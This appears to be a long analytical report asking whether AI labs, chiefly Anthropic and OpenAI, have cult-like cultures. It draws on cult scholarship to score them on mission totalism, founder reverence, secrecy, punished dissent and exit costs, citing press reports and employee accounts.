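Brian Kulik and Michelle Alarcon open *Manipulative Businesses* (2016) with Enron, WorldCom, Bernard Madoff's investment firm and other notorious cases. They describe a type of company they call a "secular business cult", whose features include an ultrastrong culture, internal competition, tools for efficient operations, formalized manipulation, and deceptive messages that leaders repeat constantly. Many honest companies share the first three features, so manipulation and deception do more to set these companies apart. But Kulik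 and Alarcon concede, in a passage that Wheeler quotes, that a "considerable gray area" remains between strong cultures and business cults.

Observers can also disagree about a single company, even when they point to the same meetings and slogans. Gideon Kunda's *Engineering Culture* is a study, based on close observation, of a large technology company whose culture management writers had celebrated. Admirers thought the culture led employees to perform at their best and find personal fulfillment. Critics saw it as a tyrannical attempt to shape what employees thought and felt.

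### A first-hand comparison

Ernst Graamans, who teaches culture and leadership at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, has personal experience of both kinds of organization. In *The blurry line between corporation and cult* (2024), he compares them using Lifton's eight features of thought reform. His method is retrospective autoethnography, in which researchers treat their own past experiences as data. From 2012 to 2020, he worked at a consultancy that advised boards on strategy, culture and leadership.

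Graamans concluded that corporations are akin to cults "in all aspects" of Lifton's list. But he also found a fundamental difference in that a corporation can't totally control its employees' environment, "at least for now". Most employees go home in the evening, read what they like, and have friends who don't share the company's views. Graamans suggests that so many attempts to change corporate cultures may fail because managers try to instill values in their staff without the control that a cult has over its members.

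His evidence is his own memory, which nobody else can check, and he chose the framework himself. A culture consultant may also see companies at their most preachy, when managers are promoting new values. Still, few scholars have been inside both kinds of organization, and his conclusion fits Lifton's view that the other seven features depend on control of communication.

Graamans seems to disagree with O'Reilly and Collins, who thought companies could build strong cultures, but they may be describing different things. Granite Rock keeps out people who reject its values, which is much easier than converting people who already work there. Selective hiring can therefore produce a fervent workforce with very little indoctrination.

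If Graamans is right, finding all eight resemblances at an AI lab would show very little, because he found them in corporations generally. Evidence of unusual control over what employees hear and whom they talk to would be more informative.

### The case against the word "cult"

Many sociologists of religion think the word "cult" is itself a problem. Richardson (1993), in *Definitions of Cult*, traces it from a technical term in the work of the German scholar Ernst Troeltsch to a modern insult. Richardson also discusses proposals that scholars avoid the word and that courts exclude it from legal proceedings, because its meaning is confused and negative. Colin Campbell writes in the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society* that journalists and opponents of particular groups have used the term so carelessly that social scientists can hardly use it.

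The line is hard to draw partly because people tend to call a group a cult when they think its practices are unhealthy, and cultures differ about what is healthy. The Conversation's *What is a cult?* attributes this point to the sociologist James Beckford and gives early Christianity as an example. Romans thought it strange and dangerous that Christians would not sacrifice for the emperor. Likewise, a reporter may think that an employee who treats a job as a vocation loves it too much, and so see the company as a cult.

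The label also makes it easy to dismiss anyone who defends the group. In *Cult, New Religious Movement, or Minority Religion?*, Moore writes that opponents of new religions call scholars like her "cult apologists", an accusation that is hard to answer because few people want to be seen defending a cult. She adds that the anti-cult movement once used kidnapping and violence to make people give up their religions.

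Outsiders can also treat employees' defense of their lab as a symptom of manipulation. The psychologist Margaret Singer, who studied cults, argued in *The process of brainwashing* that successful thought reform keeps people unaware that someone is manipulating them. Wheeler goes further and proposes that the most dangerous organizational cult is one where managers and employees both sincerely believe they are in an ordinary strong culture. Either idea could be true of some company. But if outsiders take an employee's denial as evidence of manipulation, nothing she says can count in the company's favor, and they could call any company with happy staff a cult.

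Some scholars want to keep the word "cult." An essay reproduced on the website Pagans Path acknowledges that the word carries heavy prejudice and that no group accepts the label without protest, but argues that social scientists should not abandon the concept just because the public misuses it.

Lifton, and Tourish and Pinnington, treated cultism as a matter of degree, so a company can be assessed against a graded list of practices without an agreed boundary between a strong culture and a cult-like one. Whether a company fires its critics, for example, is a factual question that people can answer without deciding what to call the company. Somebody still has to choose which practices go on the list, and calling the result "cult-like" is still an insult, so the individual findings are more useful than the label.

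### The conditions that separate them

A useful test for a cult-like company can't rely on devotion, a mission that staff take very seriously, or selective hiring, because harmless companies share these features with cults. Collins, for example, found near-religious fervor at companies that sold everyday products such as tape and soap.

Four conditions do much more to separate the two:

- **Coercion.** The company gets agreement through threats, deception or pressure that a person can't reasonably refuse. Consent to a demanding job means little if the employer obtained it this way.
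- **Costly exit.** A person who leaves loses much more than the job. Schein's prisoners, who could not leave at all, are the extreme case.
- **Penalized doubt.** People who question the doctrine or the leaders lose pay, position or friends. Their colleagues then learn to keep quiet, and agreement stops being evidence of what anyone thinks.
- **Control of outside information.** The company limits what employees can hear from outsiders, or whom they can talk to, so they can't easily check what it tells them.

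These conditions reinforce one another. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Is Your Organisation a Cult?*, Manfred Kets de Vries explains that cult leaders encourage followers to cut ties with the outside world. The followers then depend on the group for more of their physical and emotional needs, which makes it harder to leave. People who find it hard to leave also have more to fear from voicing doubts.

The hardest condition to apply is that the company penalizes doubt, because even admired companies penalize some. Sam Walton said Wal-Mart didn't need anyone who wasn't serving customers or supporting those who did. But serving customers is the job, and a company may reasonably dismiss people who won't do their jobs. It is more worrying when an employee does good work but is penalized for not believing something, such as a forecast about the future of AI. Mild social disapproval is too common to count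 as a penalty, since almost anyone who criticizes a popular project meets some.

The test would miss some real manipulation, because a company that shapes its employees' beliefs gently enough has no dissenters to punish. But the alternative is to treat employees' contentment as evidence against their employer.

### How to score a lab

The four conditions make the five markers more precise. Each marker has an ordinary form, which many companies show, and a form that involves at least one of the conditions. The table also has a row for exit cost, meaning what a person loses by leaving.

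| Marker | Ordinary form | Form that raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Mission totalism | Staff believe in the mission, and managers mention it constantly | People who doubt the mission lose pay, position or good assignments |
| Founder reverence | Staff admire the founders and repeat their sayings | People who contradict the founders suffer for it, and nobody can overrule the founders |
| Secrecy | The company protects its product plans and trade secrets | The company hides facts that staff need in order to judge it, or keeps them from outside sources |
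| Social enclosure | Colleagues work long hours and become friends | The company restricts outside contact, or makes staff depend on it for housing or a social life |
| Punished dissent | Managers hear criticism and reject it | Critics lose jobs, pay, status or friends |
| Exit cost | Leavers give up future pay and miss their colleagues | Leavers lose pay or shares they have already earned, owe the company money, or may not criticize it |

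Each lab gets one of four scores on each row:

- **Strong:** the lab shows the form in the right-hand column repeatedly or as a matter of policy, and documents or several named witnesses confirm it.
- **Partial:** there is good evidence of that form, but it is limited to one incident, one part of the workforce, one element of the description or a policy the lab has since dropped. Several independent anonymous accounts that agree can also justify this score.
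- **Weak:** good evidence shows only the ordinary form, or shows the lab tolerating what a cult would punish. "Weak" describes the marker here, and the evidence for it may be excellent.
- **Unknown:** nobody has published enough to tell.

A score stays "unknown" if the only evidence is a single anonymous accusation or the company's own assurance that it welcomes criticism. The scores are not added into a total because some rows are more serious than others and no researcher has shown how to weigh them.

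If there are no reports of a practice at a lab, this report scores it as unknown rather than absent. An unknown score is not grounds for suspicion either. A lab that frightened its staff into silence would produce few complaints, so counting silence as evidence of absence would favor the most controlling companies. Press coverage of the four labs is also uneven. This rule loses some information, because silence means more when many people have left a company, are free to talk, and have been questioned by reporters. But outsiders seldom know whether all of those conditions hold.

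Suppose a company called Larkfield builds water-purification plants. Its 600 employees read the mission aloud at the start of every meeting, which visitors find creepy. Three named former engineers say they told the whole staff that the plants saved fewer lives than Larkfield advertised, and that the company later promoted two of the three. This is weak evidence of both mission totalism and punished dissent.

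Larkfield's founder controls most of the votes, and minutes disclosed in a lawsuit show her overruling a unanimous board. Nobody has reported that people who contradict her suffer for it, so Larkfield only partly meets the criterion of founder reverence. About half the staff live in company apartments, and a newspaper has published a lease that bans overnight guests. Because the ban affects only some employees, Larkfield also only partly meets the criterion of social enclosure.

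Court records show that anyone who quits Larkfield within three years must repay $40,000 in training costs, and that the company has sued five people to collect. This is strong evidence that Larkfield makes it expensive to leave. The evidence of secrecy is weaker. An anonymous poster alleges that managers hid failed safety tests from staff, but this can't be confirmed without the test results or named witnesses who saw them.

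## Does the mission work as an unquestionable belief system?

The four labs describe their purposes in much grander terms than most companies do. OpenAI committed in its 2018 charter to ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Anthropic says its purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. DeepMind's founders wanted to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. When Musk launched xAI in 2023, he said its goal was to "understand the true nature of the universe".

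A lab's grand language about its mission proves little, since Disney also claims to be in the business of making people happy. Mission totalism counts toward a lab's score only when people who doubt the mission lose pay, position or good assignments.

It also matters which claims employees may not doubt. Almost nobody at a lab disputes that AI ought to benefit people. But reasonable people do reject some of the claims behind the mission, such as that AGI is coming soon or that the world is safer if this particular company builds it. Fortune quoted a tweet in which Altman said AGI is "probably necessary for humanity to survive", and also quoted Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who called AGI "just silly". Someone who agreed with Recht would be an odd hire for OpenAI. But if the mission is an ordinary one, an employee who only thought Altman was exaggerating should be safe there.

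### OpenAI and "feel the AGI"

The best-known story about religion at a lab comes from Hao and Warzel's November 2023 article in The Atlantic. They reported that Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, led employees in a chant of "Feel the AGI!" at the company's 2022 holiday party. People who worked with him told the reporters that he had started to behave like a spiritual leader. Articles that only repeat this story are not additional evidence for it.

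Other accounts of Sutskever are similar. Josh Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, joined in 2017 and remembers Sutskever climbing on tables to give impassioned speeches about a future like science fiction, according to techyes' *Ilya Sutskever would get up on tables to give speeches in the*, which appears to be a copy of another outlet's item. Hetzner and Ivanova (2025) report in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker for the day when* that around the summer of 2023 Sutskever was telling staff they would need protection once they created AGI.

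All these stories are about one man, who left OpenAI in 2024. They suggest that a very senior scientist could talk this way at work without anyone stopping him. They don't show that anyone had to join in, and chanting at a holiday party is weak evidence that people believed what they chanted.

The Atlantic article also contains evidence against an unquestionable doctrine. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) thought the article strongly supported the theory that Altman's brief removal came from deep disagreements inside OpenAI about safety and the speed of commercialization. According to Big Think, nobody in that dispute contested the founding goal. Altman's side argued that only a for-profit company could raise enough money to build AGI, while the other side thought private capital would interfere with AGI's purpose. If a company's directors fire its chief executive amid such a dispute,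 the company has no settled doctrine about how to pursue its mission. But churches also split over interpretation, and both factions at OpenAI justified their positions by the mission, which is part of what mission totalism means.

OpenAI's score depends more on Hao's 2020 report that the company tied pay to how well employees adhered to the charter. This was paying people for doing their jobs if adherence meant working on projects consistent with the charter, but it cost doubters money if adherence meant professing belief. The report is also almost seven years old, and the policy may have ended since then. The evidence of mission totalism at OpenAI barely qualifies as partial.

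There is very little comparable evidence about Google DeepMind or xAI. Their missions are as grand as the other labs', but reporters have not described how belief in those missions affects hiring, pay or daily work, so both labs score "unknown".

### Hiring for belief at Anthropic

Anthropic tests belief before it hires anyone. Axios' *Scoop* reported in August 2026 that all candidates go through a culture interview. An employee nominated for the task conducts it. Former employees told the Post that even back-office and policy recruits faced one. Anthropic has held these interviews since its founding, according to Daniela Amodei.

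One applicant told Axios they were asked how they would feel if Anthropic someday abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. Other applicants remembered a milder question about safety and revenue, perhaps because the company suggests questions to interviewers but doesn't fully script them. Two former employees said the stock question was not part of the process in their time, and posts on Blind, an anonymous site for discussing employers, suggest it was in use by 2025 at the latest. One poster said they had answered honestly that they would not be happy, and that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". This is weak evidence that anyone was rejected because of the answer.

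The question would be a strange test for dogma, because it asks candidates to accept that Anthropic might stop building AI. Someone who believed the company must lead the field no matter what should fail it. It is probably better at identifying people who want the shares, and Anthropic had good reason to look for them by then.

Candidates do fail the interview. 星島日報's *Anthropic爆驚人內幕 「企業文化如邪教」* (2026), a Chinese-language retelling of the Post's report, reports that the candidate who got the "ready for the cult" text had just failed it. According to the article, candidates receive a reading pack before the interview, built around two long essays by Dario Amodei, and the interviewer then questions them on his ideas. The article compares this to an examination in doctrine, but it would also be a reasonable way to check whether a candidate had prepared.

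In the extracts on Slashdot, the Post writes that Amodei's essays and talks have established beliefs that people at Anthropic treat as "obvious, urgent and righteous". 星島日報's retelling of the Post's report is more alarming, because it says nobody may question these beliefs. Every profession has things its members treat as obvious, so the Post's wording describes a strong culture rather than the totalist one in the Chinese version. The Post lists three of the beliefs: that AI is bound to surpass people, that the US has to hold back China's progress in AI, and that Claude may be conscious. The third expresses uncertainty, which is unusual in a creed.

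Amodei also asks people who accept an offer to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices made them choose it, according to *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned* (Fore, 2026). In a 2024 talk, he described asking them to write a list of reasons. His stated aim is to embarrass rivals into copying the practices. But a newcomer who writes such a list may also be persuading herself, as Tourish and colleagues would expect. Nobody has reported that Anthropic penalizes people who don't do this.

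All of this is selection and encouragement. Granite Rock, the rock-and-asphalt company that Collins admired, also keeps out people who reject its ideology. Being turned down for a job is much less serious than losing one you were doing well. How doubters fare after they join is more informative, and the closest account of that is by a doubter.

### A junior employee's doubts

Anthropic had about forty people when Vendrov arrived in late 2022. His memoir is only one junior employee's memory of a few months, as he warns.

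The recruiter asked Vendrov whether he would like to pledge to donate two-thirds of his equity, and added that all the co-founders had done so. Vendrov found it "a bit ambiguous" whether the offer depended on his answer, and he said yes. The pledge may have been an expensive condition of joining Anthropic, or the recruiter may have been passing on an invitation that the founders had already accepted. Candidates who can't tell which it is will usually agree in case the offer depends on it.

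A lunch conversation is the best single piece of evidence about doubt at early Anthropic. Somebody remarked that they were all there because they were worried about existential risk. Vendrov's teammate disagreed, saying that some of them thought the technology was cool and wanted to build cool things with it. There was an awkward pause, the first speaker nodded, and they changed the subject. Even when the company had forty people, most of them recruited from the AI safety community, someone had joined for another reason and could say so. The pause was a mild social penalty, and people in other professions with a strong sense of purpose, such as nursing, get the same reaction when they admit to a more self-interested motive.

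Anthropic's leaders weren't consistently ascetic. The day after the company brought in a sushi chef one evening, a co-founder posted on the company's Slack that the meal set the wrong tone and he would have preferred rice and beans. Meanwhile, a colleague was bringing in a massage therapist, whose slots filled almost as soon as they were posted.

Vendrov's own doubts began in November. He had expected to help set the strategy for using AI beneficially, but found that others had already made most of the decisions. The company was automating customer support to earn revenue, so it could raise more money, train bigger models and do more research. He couldn't see how its approach to making models safe would work for much more powerful ones. But he suppressed his doubts, because his colleagues were brilliant, the leaders were "very responsive to criticism", and he knew he tended to like his own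 grand theories too much.

In December, a friend told him that he was obviously unhappy at Anthropic. He agreed, and felt that the company wasn't doing what mattered. But he wrote that he couldn't win any of the arguments, and he concluded that he needed to work harder and find stronger evidence. Later, he told his manager that he wasn't getting to work on projects he believed in. The manager advised him to work longer hours so that he could do those projects as well as the company's.

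Part of this fits what Lifton called "doctrine over person". Vendrov took his unhappiness as a sign that his arguments were weak, when it might have meant that the job was wrong for him. But nobody in the memoir orders him to think so or threatens him. He lost arguments to clever people who had spent longer on the subject, as junior researchers do elsewhere, and his colleagues may have been right about some of it. The manager's advice was bad for a man who was already struggling, though a manager at an ambitious law firm might give the same advice to an associate who wanted more interesting cases.

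The memoir does show that an articulate person can keep quiet in a company whose leaders welcome criticism. Persuasive arguments and admired colleagues were enough to cause the silence. This makes the company harder for an outsider to assess, because the silence would look the same whether or not the arguments were sound.

### Do staff worship Claude?

Rumours that some engineers worship Claude are unverified. Tech Times UK took the story from Sean Thomas, a writer for The Spectator, who attributed it to talk in Silicon Valley and discussed what it would mean if true. No engineer, named or anonymous, describes seeing or taking part in such worship.

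The same article includes a claim that candidates must pledge allegiance to AI safety and take a psychological profiling test. The claim appeared in The Information and then on Futurism, another news site, before it reached Tech Times UK. Applicants described much more ordinary interviews to Axios. Believing that Claude might be conscious doesn't amount to worshipping it, since people believe the same about octopuses and don't worship them.

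### The argument for staying ahead

Anthropic's leaders think that a safety-minded company like theirs has to be at or near the front of the race to build powerful AI, and this is the company's most distinctive belief. Their reasoning is roughly that powerful AI is coming whatever any one company does, and that some developers will be more careful with it than others. A careful company at the front can study the most capable models, show rivals that precautions are affordable, and get governments to listen, but one far behind can do little of this. Staying at the front takes enormous amounts of money, so the company has to sell products and attract investors. On this view, anything that makes it lose the lead also makes the world somewhat less safe.

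Amodei calls his version the "race to the top". Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complained, among other things, about a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Amodei's October 2026 reply, in which he agreed that the company could have handled this better but defended the theory behind it. He wrote that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company applying them is at the frontier.

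Much of the argument's early force came from the founders' distrust of OpenAI. In *他预言AI将毁灭人类，却仍在全力建造它*, a Chinese summary of The Information's feature on Amodei, 赵 cites a person who was often in contact with the founding team and who said that fear of what Sam Altman might do with AGI united the group and became its rallying cry. This is one anonymous recollection, but it fits what several former employees told Nolan about why the group left.

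The argument is reasonable, and each step might be true, but the last step is dangerous to believe because a person who accepts it can justify almost any competitive decision as a safety measure. An employee who left in 2026 told the Post that Anthropic's people would "put on our capes" and reason that, because they were the responsible ones, it was responsible for them to acquire more power.

*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) is a longer, signed criticism. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead an internal research infrastructure team, and quit about three months before publishing the letter. Zarkesh grants that Anthropic hires altruistic people and that Amodei cares immensely about the world. But Zarkesh argues that if they believe Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, they will see keeping it ahead as altruistic, and will start to see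 compromising on a safety principle to keep it ahead the same way. Zarkesh gradually became disturbed by how much it took for the company to make any decision that risked falling behind.

According to the letter, Anthropic pushes the frontier largely because it doesn't trust anyone else to lead. Evidence that OpenAI had become more trustworthy would weaken that reason, so Anthropic has an incentive to keep a low opinion of OpenAI's intentions. Individual employees have the same incentive, because people whose identity depends on doing good find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work may be doing harm. Believing that a rival is sinister makes that thought easier to dismiss, so a competitor's good acts tend to look like tricks.

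Zarkesh's example is OpenAI's decision in November 2026 to publish its base models' perplexity losses, which measure how well the models predict text. Labs guard these figures closely because they reveal how fast a company is improving. Zarkesh calls the disclosure an olive branch that could help the labs agree on how to slow down together, and worries that Anthropic will find it hard to return the trust.

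But Zarkesh also concedes that OpenAI may favor a pacing rule based on those figures because the rule would suit OpenAI. In that case, some suspicion at Anthropic would be good judgment. Anthropic's founders worked at OpenAI and formed their opinion of its leaders firsthand. Having an incentive to distrust OpenAI doesn't make Anthropic wrong to do so, and the letter makes a stronger case that the incentive exists than that it has affected what Anthropic has done.

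Zarkesh's change of mind came partly from reflection and partly from talking to different people. In the three months after leaving, Zarkesh had hundreds of conversations with employees of other labs, AI safety people and journalists, and admits to not fully appreciating "my own motivated reasoning" before then. These new acquaintances presumably had biases too. A commenter on the forum post *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* recalled an argument that having all one's friends and colleagues believe something probably distorts judgment more than owning shares does. If so, leaving a lab and joining a circle of its critics probably distorts judgment somewhat in the other direction.

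### Could evidence change the belief?

Amodei's published forecasts don't read like Lifton's "sacred science", a doctrine that nobody may question. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that AI might not advance nearly as fast as he imagines, that the risks he describes might never materialize, and that sceptics who oppose regulation have some chance of being right. He also criticized people who called for extreme actions in 2023 and 2024 without evidence to justify them. A chief executive can publish caveats and still punish employees who take them seriously, but doubters can at least quote them.

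His record as a forecaster is harder to judge. In 2019, according to 赵, the safety team he led at OpenAI held up negotiations over a $1 billion investment from Microsoft for months because it worried that GPT-3 might reach AGI. A former OpenAI executive said the team felt like a priesthood. GPT-3 didn't come close to AGI, but the team was worried about a possibility, and the fact that it didn't happen doesn't prove the worry was unfounded.

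Amodei's estimate of the risk has barely changed either. In a 2022 memo, he put the risk of catastrophe at 20 to 30 percent, and 赵, writing as Anthropic prepared to go public, reports that he puts the chance of things ending very badly at one in four. The two estimates may not describe quite the same outcome. Still, AI changed enormously between them, so either the good and bad news roughly cancelled out or Amodei doesn't revise his estimate much in response to news.

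The belief that Anthropic must stay ahead is harder to challenge with evidence than the forecasts are. Bad behavior by rivals supports the view that a responsible company has to lead, and Amodei can credit their good behavior to the race to the top. He tells Fore's readers a similar story about recruits, whose explanations eventually wear a competitor down until it has a team doing what Anthropic does. He may be right about that, but if anything rivals do can count in the belief's favor, some other test is needed that could show it to be wrong.

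Amodei wrote on November 30, 2026, that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and added, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He did not say there what evidence would change that belief. Anthropic has since removed a firmer promise that was in an earlier version of its safety policy, to pause unilaterally under certain conditions. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility, but it also gives Anthropic's leaders more discretion to decide whether the evidence is bad enough to pause.

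Anthropic's strategy has changed a good deal in practice. By Zarkesh's account, the company was at first unsure whether it should work on making models more capable. Later it meant to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually it came to see pushing toward AI that builds better AI as desirable. People don't usually revise a sacred doctrine that often. But each change made it easier for Anthropic to compete, so the changes look more like a growing company justifying ordinary business decisions than like religious dogma.

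More recent decisions go the other way. Zarkesh credits Anthropic with real sacrifices, including bringing in outside evaluators, delaying its next big training run, and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei lists other decisions he considers sacrifices, such as supporting California's AI safety law when regulation was unpopular. Axios doubts that all such choices lost Anthropic money, since its app topped the US app charts after the quarrel with the Pentagon. Delaying training is a better test because it puts Anthropic's lead at risk. If Anthropic fell clearly behind and its leaders still kept the delay, Zarkesh's criticism would be much weaker.

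Some people outside the company reject the belief in staying ahead but share most of the beliefs that lead to it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic over safety, seems to have reached a similar view. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company is trying to get AI companies to compete on safety. Anyone at Anthropic who reads the news will find the best objections to its strategy, made by people who take AI risk as seriously as Amodei does, though this doesn't prove that employees can disagree.

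### Newcomers, money and mixed motives

Some people have joined Anthropic without full faith in it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced that he was going to work there because it might be the best way for him to help the transition to advanced AI go well. He wrote that he was "not confident Anthropic is the best place for this" and wanted to find out by trying. The company hired him to help design Claude's character, one of the jobs most closely tied to its doctrine, which suggests that it does not require certainty from its employees.

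Others come for the money, and Amodei is apparently worried about this. A single anonymous source told Axios that he has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. Futurism covered the story under the headline *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats* (Landymore, 2026), but nothing in the article supports that headline. Its first sentences describe only a concern that new hires care more about pay than about the mission.

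The concern is reasonable because applicants have a strong financial reason to feign belief in the mission. Even at the price investors paid before trading began, the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million, by Fore's account, and an estimated 598 non-founder employees held more than $100 million each. Salaries were already among the best in the industry. When the rewards are this large, interviewers can't reliably tell who believes in the mission and who is pretending, and applicants have started paying thousands of dollars for coaching.

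If Amodei does have these doubts, they are some evidence against the idea that Anthropic controls what its people believe, since he seems to think it hasn't succeeded in doing so. They could also be an early sign of what Lifton called the demand for purity, in which members sort one another into the sincere and the corrupt. How managers treat employees they suspect of being mercenaries would show which interpretation is right, but so far the reports describe only the chief executive's worry and a pointed interview question.

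Growth also makes it harder to maintain a single creed. Anthropic has more than a hundred times as many employees as when Vendrov joined, and they can't all have come from the AI safety community. Even so, in *Notes on Anthropic*, the journalist Rowland Manthorpe describes noticing "an unusually strong corporate culture" there. Visitors can easily notice shared manners, but they would struggle to know how many employees privately disagree.

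The evidence of mission totalism at Anthropic is weak, even though the company puts more effort into selecting for belief than any other lab is known to, and its belief in its own leadership is hard to refute. Vendrov's teammate contradicted the mission at lunch and got an awkward silence, Anthropic hired Carlsmith, and neither Vendrov nor Zarkesh describes losing pay or position for having doubts. OpenAI scores slightly higher only because Hao asked how it set pay. If a reporter obtained Anthropic's promotion criteria, the order could easily reverse.

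## Are founders revered, and can employees overrule them?

The beliefs that Anthropic's employees share come largely from Dario Amodei's essays and talks. Employees may hold them because they find his arguments convincing, or because he is the one making them. Researchers call the second kind of influence charisma. The sociologist Max Weber, whose account most later research builds on, used the word for a quality that followers attribute to a leader when they believe he has exceptional powers and follow him for that reason. Charm, the everyday meaning of the word, is neither necessary nor sufficient for charisma in this sense, so even a shy man reading from a document can have it.

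Admiring profiles of a chief executive are poor evidence of charisma, because they describe the leader rather than the followers. Deference on matters outside the leader's expertise is better evidence. A researcher who trusts Amodei's forecasts about language models is relying on an expert. If she also accepts his opinions about war because he was right about language models, she is probably crediting him with something more than expertise. Loyalty that survives broken promises is also good evidence of charisma, since people who support a leader only for what he does should support him less when he stops doing it.

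Weber thought charisma tends to fade when a leader fails for long enough. Anthropic's employees have never had to follow Amodei through a long failure, and many have become rich under him, so nobody knows how long they would stay loyal if he failed.

Good evidence that people suffer for contradicting the founders, or that nobody can overrule them, is enough for a partial score.

### Dario Amodei's Vision Quests

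About twice a month, Amodei talks to the company for an hour, with a three- or four-page document, on subjects from product strategy to geopolitics. *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a large fraction of the staff attend, in person or by video. Employees call the talks "Dario Vision Quests", after a rite in some Native American cultures in which a person goes off alone to seek a vision. Palazzolo wrote in The Information that they have "more than slight religious overtones", though anyone who speaks every two weeks about the fate of humanity will sound somewhat religious.

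Amodei said on a podcast in February 2026 that he spends "a third, maybe 40%" of his time on Anthropic's culture. He wants everyone to feel the mission and to trust that their colleagues are there "for the right reason". Spending that much of a chief executive's time on culture shows how hard he tries to shape what employees believe, but not how well he succeeds. He also answers questions at the talks and on his own Slack channel, whereas in Tourish and Pinnington's account of corporate cultism, communication about the leader's vision goes only from the top down.

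The name of the talks is a staff joke, which Amodei at first resisted because it sounded psychedelic. The joke is some evidence against reverence, since people who see their leader in a semi-divine light don't usually tease him about his visions. But this evidence is limited, because the joke is affectionate, employees risk nothing by repeating it now that Amodei uses the abbreviation "DVQ" himself, and people also joke about things they go along with.

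Some employees joke that Amodei has "Sama Derangement Syndrome", after Sam Altman's Twitter handle, meaning that he worries about Altman beyond reason. Weinberg heard this secondhand, from people who had spoken with the employees. Still, distrust of Altman is one of the reasons Anthropic exists, so employees who make this joke are mocking the founder's judgment on a matter he takes very seriously.

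The best-known comparison of Amodei to a religious leader, made by an investor, looks milder in context. It comes just after Weinberg explains how Amodei divides the work with his sister, Daniela. Amodei leads through essays and Slack messages and weighs in on large strategic questions, such as whether Anthropic should develop its own chips. He leaves pay, reorganizations and most of the organization chart to her. The investor may have meant mainly that Amodei preaches while someone else manages, which is fairly common in companies with two strong founders.

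Weinberg and 赵 both attribute the remark to one major investor. 新智元's *硅谷万亿AI帝国CEO，竟是双面“末日教主”！* (2026), another Chinese account of the same feature, presents it as close to a consensus among Anthropic's investors, though all of these articles draw on one person's opinion.

新智元 also reports an employee's claim that Amodei can see the future. The quotation is unconfirmed, and a translator could easily turn praise for a good forecaster into talk of prophecy. Weinberg has a more reliable version, from an employee who knows Amodei well and says, "He has the singularity in his head at all times." The singularity is the point at which AI systems begin to automate invention, beyond human control. The employee could have meant that Amodei has special insight into it, or only that he never stops thinking about it.

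Weinberg describes a meeting in which Anthropic's economists presented a rough model of the singularity to Amodei. A slow singularity might add half a percentage point to US growth and leave employment largely intact, while a fast one might add four points and raise unemployment significantly. Amodei told them their results matched what he already thought. A meeting like this could start the loop of exaggerated agreement that Tourish and Pinnington describe, but it would look the same if Amodei and the economists had reached similar views independently. A meeting in which the economists told him he was wrong would be much better evidence about the company, however he responded.

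### Do employees defer to him?

The Post comes closest to reporting that employees defer to Amodei outside his expertise. In passages reproduced on Slashdot, its reporters write that a belief that Anthropic, and Amodei, "know what's best for the world" is at the core of the culture. Amodei trained as a biophysicist and has spent his career in AI, so a general belief in his judgment about the world would go well beyond his record. But this is the reporters' summary of their interviews, and it doesn't show how many employees hold the belief or whether they would still hold it if Amodei said something they found foolish.

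Anthropic's researchers complicated the company's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon, according to *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026). This is some evidence that they don't simply defer to leadership, but Amodei had himself refused the Pentagon's demand to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude, so the researchers may have been holding him to a position he had already taken.

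A person close to Amodei told Weinberg that employees can argue with the chief executive on Slack and that he replies "in good faith as a peer". That source may be biased, but Vendrov, who has no obvious reason to flatter anyone, also remembered leaders who responded well to criticism.

Amodei's co-founders have refused him at least once. In Anthropic's early days, his girlfriend, now his wife, discussed taking a job at the company or raising a fund to invest in it. A group built around a revered leader usually favors his partner, but according to a person directly familiar with the matter, the co-founders were unreceptive because of the relationship. She has never held a formal position there.

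Outsiders have had less success changing Amodei's mind. When a director suggested that Anthropic run a charm offensive about the benefits of AI, he rejected the idea. Few people close to the company could name anyone who influences him much apart from his wife and his six co-founders. This is a weakness in how Anthropic makes decisions, but it doesn't necessarily mean that employees revere him.

Amodei has given his staff reasons to be disappointed. Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause and taken investment from the governments of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, although Amodei has written that AI should help democracies weaken autocracies from within. He told employees that refusing to let any bad person benefit from Anthropic's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on".

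Most employees stayed, as one would expect if they were following a charismatic leader, but also if they found the explanations convincing, wanted to keep their shares, or thought every other lab was worse. And their loyalty has limits. When Coxon quit and publicly attacked Anthropic's safety practices, several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns under their own names, which people who think their leader knows best don't usually do.

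### Altman's removal and return

The largest public display of loyalty to an AI founder took place at OpenAI. On November 17, 2023, the company's board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and gave employees almost no further explanation. Sutskever was one of the directors who voted to remove him. Brockman was removed as chairman and quit the same day.

Negotiations over the weekend failed, and the board named an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any employees who wanted to follow them. On November 20, employees released a letter threatening to take the Microsoft jobs unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. About 500 people signed at first, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees eventually did. Sutskever signed too, and said publicly that he regretted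 his part in the firing.

Altman returned four days after his removal, and most of the directors who had fired him left the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

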